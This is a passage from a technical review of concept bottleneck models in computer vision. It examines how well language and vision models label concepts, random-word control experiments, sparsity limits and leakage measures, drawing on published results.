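The main question about M-CBM is whether GPT-4.1 labels images correctly. De Santis and colleagues tested this on 293 human-labelled attributes of the CUB birds. GPT-4.1's labels matched the human ones 69.5% of the time when it was given 25 images at once, and 74.0% when it was given one at a time. Labelling images one at a time would raise the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. The human labels contain many errors, so GPT-4.1's true accuracy may be higher. However, the test used attributes written by people, and names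 from an autoencoder could be harder to apply. One such name described skin tone but ended up as a concept for moles, apparently because the highlighting had made GPT-4.1 focus on the skin around them.

Choi and Lim had GPT-4o name each unit from its five strongest images, with the irrelevant regions blacked out. They then had LLaVA-NeXT do the same and compared the two sets of names using an OpenAI text model. The average similarity was 0.86, which they consider strong agreement. But "textured" and "knitted fringe" score 0.81 by the same measure, and only the second would help a user. Agreement also doesn't show that the names are correct, since both models saw the same five images and could make the same mistake.

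In V2C-CBM, by He and colleagues, each concept is a phrase from the start, so there are no directions to name. The researchers show example concepts but didn't ask people to rate them.

### Directions without a name, and the need for images

Some directions may have no good name. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), more than nine in ten sampled features got no name under a rule based on how much of a feature's activity a single object category covers. A feature for a colour or texture could fail that rule and still be easy to describe. But *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives examples of vision-model features that people named neither confidently nor accurately.

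Forcing a name on such a direction can make an explanation useless. DN-CBM, a 2024 method, uses the autoencoder's units as the bottleneck and names each one with the nearest word in a vocabulary. In De Santis and colleagues' examples, its explanation for a photograph of a shrike includes "kramer" and "flea", and the one for a melanoma consists mainly of "magnesium" and "ted". The units may have carried useful information, but no user could tell from these names what it was.

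These directions are hard to screen out automatically. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that established interpretability measures for vision autoencoders did not correlate with one another or with a score for automatic descriptions that they validated in a user study. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also notes that, in language models, one description can fit unrelated features. If two different directions received the same vague name, M-CBM's merging step would combine them.

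Learned dictionaries also need images before they can supply concepts, while LLaVA can answer a prompt about a class that has no photographs. This affects comparisons that use few labelled images. PCBM-ReD beat LaBo by an average of five points with 1 to 16 labelled images per class, but it had already used the whole training set, without labels, to find and select its concepts. ConceptScope's autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, also works on photographs of food and scenes, though Choi and Lim recommend training a new one for medical images.

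Learned concepts suit the encoder they were extracted from. When Gong and colleagues built a bottleneck on one encoder with concepts extracted from another, accuracy fell. A team that replaces its image encoder may therefore have to retrain the autoencoder and name its directions again. With a prompted concept set, it could keep the concepts and only recompute the scores.

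## Testing whether the concepts matter: random words and expert labels

Concept sets from very different sources often give almost the same accuracy. Either they all describe the classes well, or the classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on what the concepts describe. A simple test that helps tell these cases apart is to replace the concepts with words that describe nothing in the images and see whether accuracy falls.

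### Random words and Roman law

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, ran this test on eight datasets. They compared visual features that GPT-3 had listed for the classes with phrases of one to five random English words. CLIP scored the images on each set, and a linear layer predicted the class from the scores. Five of the datasets gave these accuracies:

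| Dataset | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 features | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

With four concepts per dataset, GPT-3's features did clearly better than random phrases. With 512, the random phrases came within a point of them on four of these datasets and within three points on the bird dataset.

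In 2026, Tapli and colleagues used even less suitable concepts. One set contained 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "qkfns", and another contained words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "mancipatio". On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear bottlenecks reached more than 85% accuracy with either set, compared with 87.96% with GPT-3's concepts. A linear probe reached 91.30%.

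### Two linear layers make one

A plain bottleneck computes W E v, where the rows of E are the concepts' text embeddings, and a linear probe computes A v. The two agree on every image if W E = A. Suppose that E has full column rank, meaning that its rows include as many independent directions as v has dimensions. Then EᵀE has an inverse, and the choice

W = A (EᵀE)⁻¹ Eᵀ

gives W E = A (EᵀE)⁻¹ EᵀE = A. The bottleneck can therefore reproduce any linear probe, whatever the concepts mean.

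The invented classifier that mistook a dimly lit tiger for a lion shows this in two dimensions. Multiplying its weights by its concepts' embeddings gives (2.6, −2.2) for tiger and (−0.3, 2.6) for lion. Two meaningless strings can do the same job (their embeddings are invented too):

| Concept | Embedding | Score for the image | Weight for tiger | Weight for lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qkfns | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | −2.75 | 3.25 |
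| tihgu | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 4.25 | −2.25 |

The logits are again 0.76 for tiger and 1.32 for lion, and the two classifiers would also agree on every other image. But a user who sees the tiger's stripes can't correct either bottleneck score, because neither has a meaning.

Yan and colleagues suggested that random words work because their CLIP embeddings are nearly orthogonal. This may not be true, since Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between random captions. The argument only needs the embeddings to be linearly independent, but when the rows of E point in similar directions, the right W may contain very large weights that training is slow to find. This could be why a classifier that Yan and colleagues trained directly on the image embeddings beat both sets of 512 concepts. It reached 79.95% on the cars, about five points more than either set.

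They also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". These phrases are very similar and cover few independent directions, so a large set of them did worse than a large set of random words. Small sets of the colour phrases did better than small sets of random words, because colours, unlike most random words, help identify birds.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng, in *VLG-CBM* (2024), worked out how much a smaller set can lose. In their analysis, the concept layer contains random numbers from a normal distribution instead of trained weights or text embeddings. Let w be the weight vector of any linear classifier on d-dimensional embeddings. With k random concepts, the expected squared error in reproducing that classifier's output satisfies

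E(k) ≤ λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. The k random rows span a random k-dimensional part of the space, and the final layer can rebuild only the component of w that lies in that part. On average, this component has k/d of w's squared length, so the possible error shrinks steadily as concepts are added.

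The argument assumes that W can take any value. LaBo's weights are all positive, so it cannot reproduce many probes. The assumption also fails for Label-Free CBM, which Tapli and colleagues count among the affected methods. Its two layers do multiply into one matrix, but it allows only a few dozen nonzero weights per class, and the W that reproduces a probe generally has no zeros.

### The LLaVA study's small gaps

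Mehra and colleagues used a plain linear bottleneck with no such restriction. Their scoring model was the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 512 dimensions, and they used five concepts per class:

| Dataset | Rows of E | Share of the 512 dimensions that the rows can span |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | at most 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | at most 98% |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | all |

On ImageNet, almost any 5,000 different phrases would probably let the layer reproduce every linear probe. On CIFAR-100, 500 random directions would miss an average of 2.3% of the squared length of a probe's weights. The number of concepts severely limits what the layer can learn only on CIFAR-10.

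All the comparisons between concept sources used CIFAR-100 and 500 concepts, so the layer could learn nearly the same classifiers whether the concepts came from LLaVA with images, LLaVA without images or GPT-3. Gaps of about a point or less between the sources are what one would expect even if the wording made no difference. This is an inference, since Mehra and colleagues did not try random words. Yan and colleagues did, using the same version of CLIP, and found a gap of only 0.15 points on CIFAR-100 with 512 concepts. The inference also fits the experiment on the number of concepts, in which the advantage of discriminative concepts over randomly picked ones shrank as the set grew from 100 to 1,000.

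The concept set could still affect the coreset through the course of training. In a linear probe, one step of gradient descent on an image changes A by −η g vᵀ, where g is the prediction error and η the step size. In the bottleneck, the same step changes W by −η g (E v)ᵀ, which changes the product W E by

−η g vᵀ EᵀE

The extra factor EᵀE makes the layer learn faster in directions that many concepts share. If a third of the phrases mention fur, for example, the layer tends to learn differences in fur early. Mehra and colleagues average each image's margin over all epochs, so an image that depends on slowly learned directions gets a lower score, even if the final classifier is the same.

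Repeating the CIFAR-100 experiment with 500 random strings in place of LLaVA's attributes would show how much the attributes contribute to the choice of images. If the resulting coreset were as good as LLaVA's, they would be contributing nothing. The test needs no prompting, and training the linear layer takes only minutes, though the ResNet-18 still has to be trained as usual.

### A non-linear concept layer

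Tapli and colleagues try to prevent the collapse with a nonlinear concept layer. It passes the image embedding through a linear layer, a ReLU and a second linear layer. It is trained so that its outputs match the concept scores from a model that embeds images and texts together, which in this test is SAIL rather than CLIP. A separate linear layer then predicts the class from these outputs.

Accuracy now depended on the concepts. On ImageNet100, it was about 85% with GPT-3's concepts and about 25 points lower, or roughly 60%, with random strings. Random strings still did far better than guessing, which gives 1%.

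The remaining accuracy is less surprising when the layers are written out. Let r be the outputs of the ReLU and B the second linear layer, leaving out constant terms. The class scores are

logits = W B r

and W B is again a single matrix. If there are at least as many concepts as hidden units and B has full column rank, the final layer can act as a linear probe on r. The concepts then influence the prediction only by determining what r learned to represent. Random strings may lower accuracy because they are poor training targets, and the drop doesn't prove that the classifier uses each concept for what its name describes.

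The ReLU also lowered accuracy, from 87.96% to 82.27% with GPT-3's concepts. Tapli and colleagues recovered about three points by training the final layer both to predict the labels and to imitate a linear probe. The probe uses no concepts, and they acknowledge that the resulting models need further checks for leakage, which is class information that enters the concept scores without being part of the concepts.

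### Limiting the concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts the final layer can use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the number of nonzero weights in W divided by the number of classes. At an NEC of 5, a user can read every concept that supports a class, and the final layer cannot combine hundreds of arbitrary directions into a probe.

They compared several methods at this limit, using a small version of CLIP for the image embeddings:

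| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 67.55% | 29.52% | 25.37% | 18.04% |
| LM4CV | 53.72% | 14.64% | 3.63% | 3.77% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 41.97% | 24.27% |
| Label-Free CBM | 84.05% | 56.52% | 31.35% | 52.88% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 60.38% | 59.74% |

A random layer is no longer competitive with the best methods, and methods differ much more than in unrestricted comparisons. LM4CV, the method of Yan and colleagues, does worse than random numbers. Its final layer connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for the whole dataset.

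VLG-CBM, proposed by Srivastava and colleagues, takes its concepts from a language model and checks them with the detector Grounding DINO. In each training image, the detector searches for the concepts listed for that image's class. The method deletes any concept the detector never finds, which removes some non-visual ones, and uses the remaining detections as labels to train the concept layer.

Random concepts can still score well under the limit. With a network that had already learned to classify the CUB species, a random layer reached 68.91% accuracy at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.51% for Label-Free CBM and 75.79% for VLG-CBM. That network's embeddings probably separate the species so well that even random combinations of their features are informative.

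VLG-CBM's labels, like those of PS-CBM, depend on the class, so its concept layer can also pass this test by recognising classes instead of concepts. Five meaningless strings per class, marked as present in all of that class's images, would work just as well. The test therefore needs a second control, in which the labels still depend on the class but the concept names are random.

Showing users only the five largest weights per class explains a model's predictions less faithfully if the model was trained without a limit on the number of weights. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the top five weights per class on the bird dataset, 49% of Label-Free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which already used five weights per class on average.

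The choice of concepts also matters more when the set is small. With eight concepts for all 200 bird species, Yan and colleagues got 31.67% accuracy when they asked GPT-3 for useful features and 19.64% when they asked for "useless" ones. To choose a small set, they train K vectors to classify the images while keeping the vectors close to CLIP's text embeddings, then take the GPT-3 feature nearest to each vector. On the birds, 32 features chosen this way gave 60.27% accuracy, compared with 40.58% for 32 picked at random from the same list.

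### Measuring relevance before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to reject an irrelevant concept set before training a classifier. They assume that a good set gives each image a few high scores, while unrelated words all score about the same. Let c_j be an image's standardised score for concept j. A softmax turns the scores into shares,

p_j = exp(c_j) / Σₗ exp(c_l)

and the entropy of the shares is

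H = −Σⱼ p_j log p_j

Lower entropy means fewer concepts stand out. For example, four concepts with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 have shares of 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the entropy is 0.92. Four equal scores would give 1.39. The measure uses only the 100 highest scores for each image, so that concept sets of different sizes are comparable, and averages the entropy over the images. A second version averages the scores within each class first, which shows whether the concepts suit the classes.

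The results for single images depend heavily on the model that does the scoring:

| Concept set | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB birds, SAIL | CUB birds, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

The highest possible value is log 100, about 4.61. With SAIL, GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet100 score clearly higher than the other sets. With CLIP, they score about the same as the Roman law concepts, and on the birds the Roman law concepts score higher than the attributes people labelled. Tapli and colleagues write that the measure reliably detects suitable sets across models, but their figures don't support this for CLIP, the usual scoring model for bottlenecks.

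Low entropy also doesn't show that the highest-scoring concepts are correct. A class name would probably result in very low entropy, and so would a wrong attribute that CLIP scored confidently.

They also used entropy to clean a set of concepts, a quarter of which were random strings. Of the concepts removed this way, 17.9% were random strings, compared with 13.7% when concepts were deleted at random. These figures are puzzling, because about 25% of randomly deleted concepts should be random strings. Even if the comparison is sound, most of the concepts that the entropy measure removed were real attributes.

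### Good concepts with wrong scores

Random-word tests can detect when a classifier works even though its concepts are irrelevant. A bottleneck can also fail with well-chosen concepts if CLIP scores them incorrectly. For example, "black wings" is a good concept for a bird dataset, but the explanation is false if CLIP gives it a high score for a bird with brown wings. A better prompt to the generator can fix only the first problem. To detect the second, researchers have to compare the scores with human labels for each concept.

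Debole and colleagues made this comparison on three datasets with such labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, such as "red wall", and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains celebrity photographs with 39 concepts, such as "wearing hat", and the task is to predict the recorded gender. The third was the CUB bird dataset. Every model used the dataset's own concepts, so the results could not be affected by a generator choosing poor ones.

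They first tested three models as labellers. The figures average precision and recall over the "present" and "absent" labels, and then over the concepts:

| Labeller | Shapes: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Birds: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Small LLaVA model | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

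CLIP did poorly on the birds even though Debole and colleagues used some of the human labels to set its cutoff for each concept. All three models did poorly on the simple shapes, probably because the scenes look unlike their training images.

Grounding DINO's result on birds may be inflated. After Koh and colleagues' majority vote, all birds of a species in CUB have the same labels for the 112 concepts. If the detector searched only for concepts listed for the bird's species, as in the original VLG-CBM, the list had already ruled out most possible errors.

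Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the labels or scores. The next table gives the F1 score for the classes and the AUC for the concepts. AUC measures how well a concept's scores rank images that have the concept above images that don't.

| Bottleneck | Shapes: class F1 / concept AUC | Faces: class F1 / concept AUC | Birds: class F1 / concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
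| Small LLaVA model | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-Free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

(On the usual AUC scale, 0.5 is chance and 0.25 would be much worse than guessing. The published values may use another scale, so they are more useful for comparing the models than as absolute figures.)

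On the bird images, Label-Free CBM classified almost as well as the bottleneck with human labels, although its concepts were far less accurate. Because its concept layer is linear and the image network had already learned the species, the concept outputs can be badly named and still contain enough information to tell the birds apart.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They train one classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, they contain information beyond those labels. The measure averages this advantage over all lengths of the list, counting negative values as zero, and rescales it so that the maximum is 1.

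Leakage was severe on the faces, at 0.99 for the small LLaVA model's labels, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.53 for Label-Free CBM. With human labels, it was still 0.41. On the birds, no model exceeded 0.10, but low leakage isn't always a good sign, because a model that can hardly predict the class has little leakage to measure. LaBo, for example, scored 0.01 on the birds but classified them very poorly.

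Debole and colleagues write in their abstract that concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated, but their detailed results show that this depends on the measure of quality. Across 75 trained models, concept AUC had a correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement, which is high when each learned concept carries information about only one true concept. Its correlation with a measure of unwanted links between concepts was −0.76. Concept AUC was only weakly related to class accuracy and leakage. Models with accurate concepts therefore tended to separate them well too, but high class accuracy did not indicate that a model's concepts were accurate or well separated.

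Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same mismatch with CLIP and concepts chosen by experts. On CUB, with 312 concepts, class accuracy was 75.84% but concept accuracy was 24.43%. On AwA2, an animal dataset with 85 concepts, the figures were 90.14% and 49.02%. CLIP often assigned a bird's main colour to the wrong parts, so a mostly red bird with black wings might get a high score for "red wings".

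They added a linear layer that corrects CLIP's score for each concept, and trained it with human labels for a few images per class. For the unlabelled images, a second training term makes the concept scores similar within a class and different between classes. Concept accuracy rose to 63.53% on the birds and 81.13% on the animals, and class accuracy rose by 5.6 and 3.1 points respectively.

The second term suits attributes that all members of a class share, but it could cause errors with features that vary from photograph to photograph.
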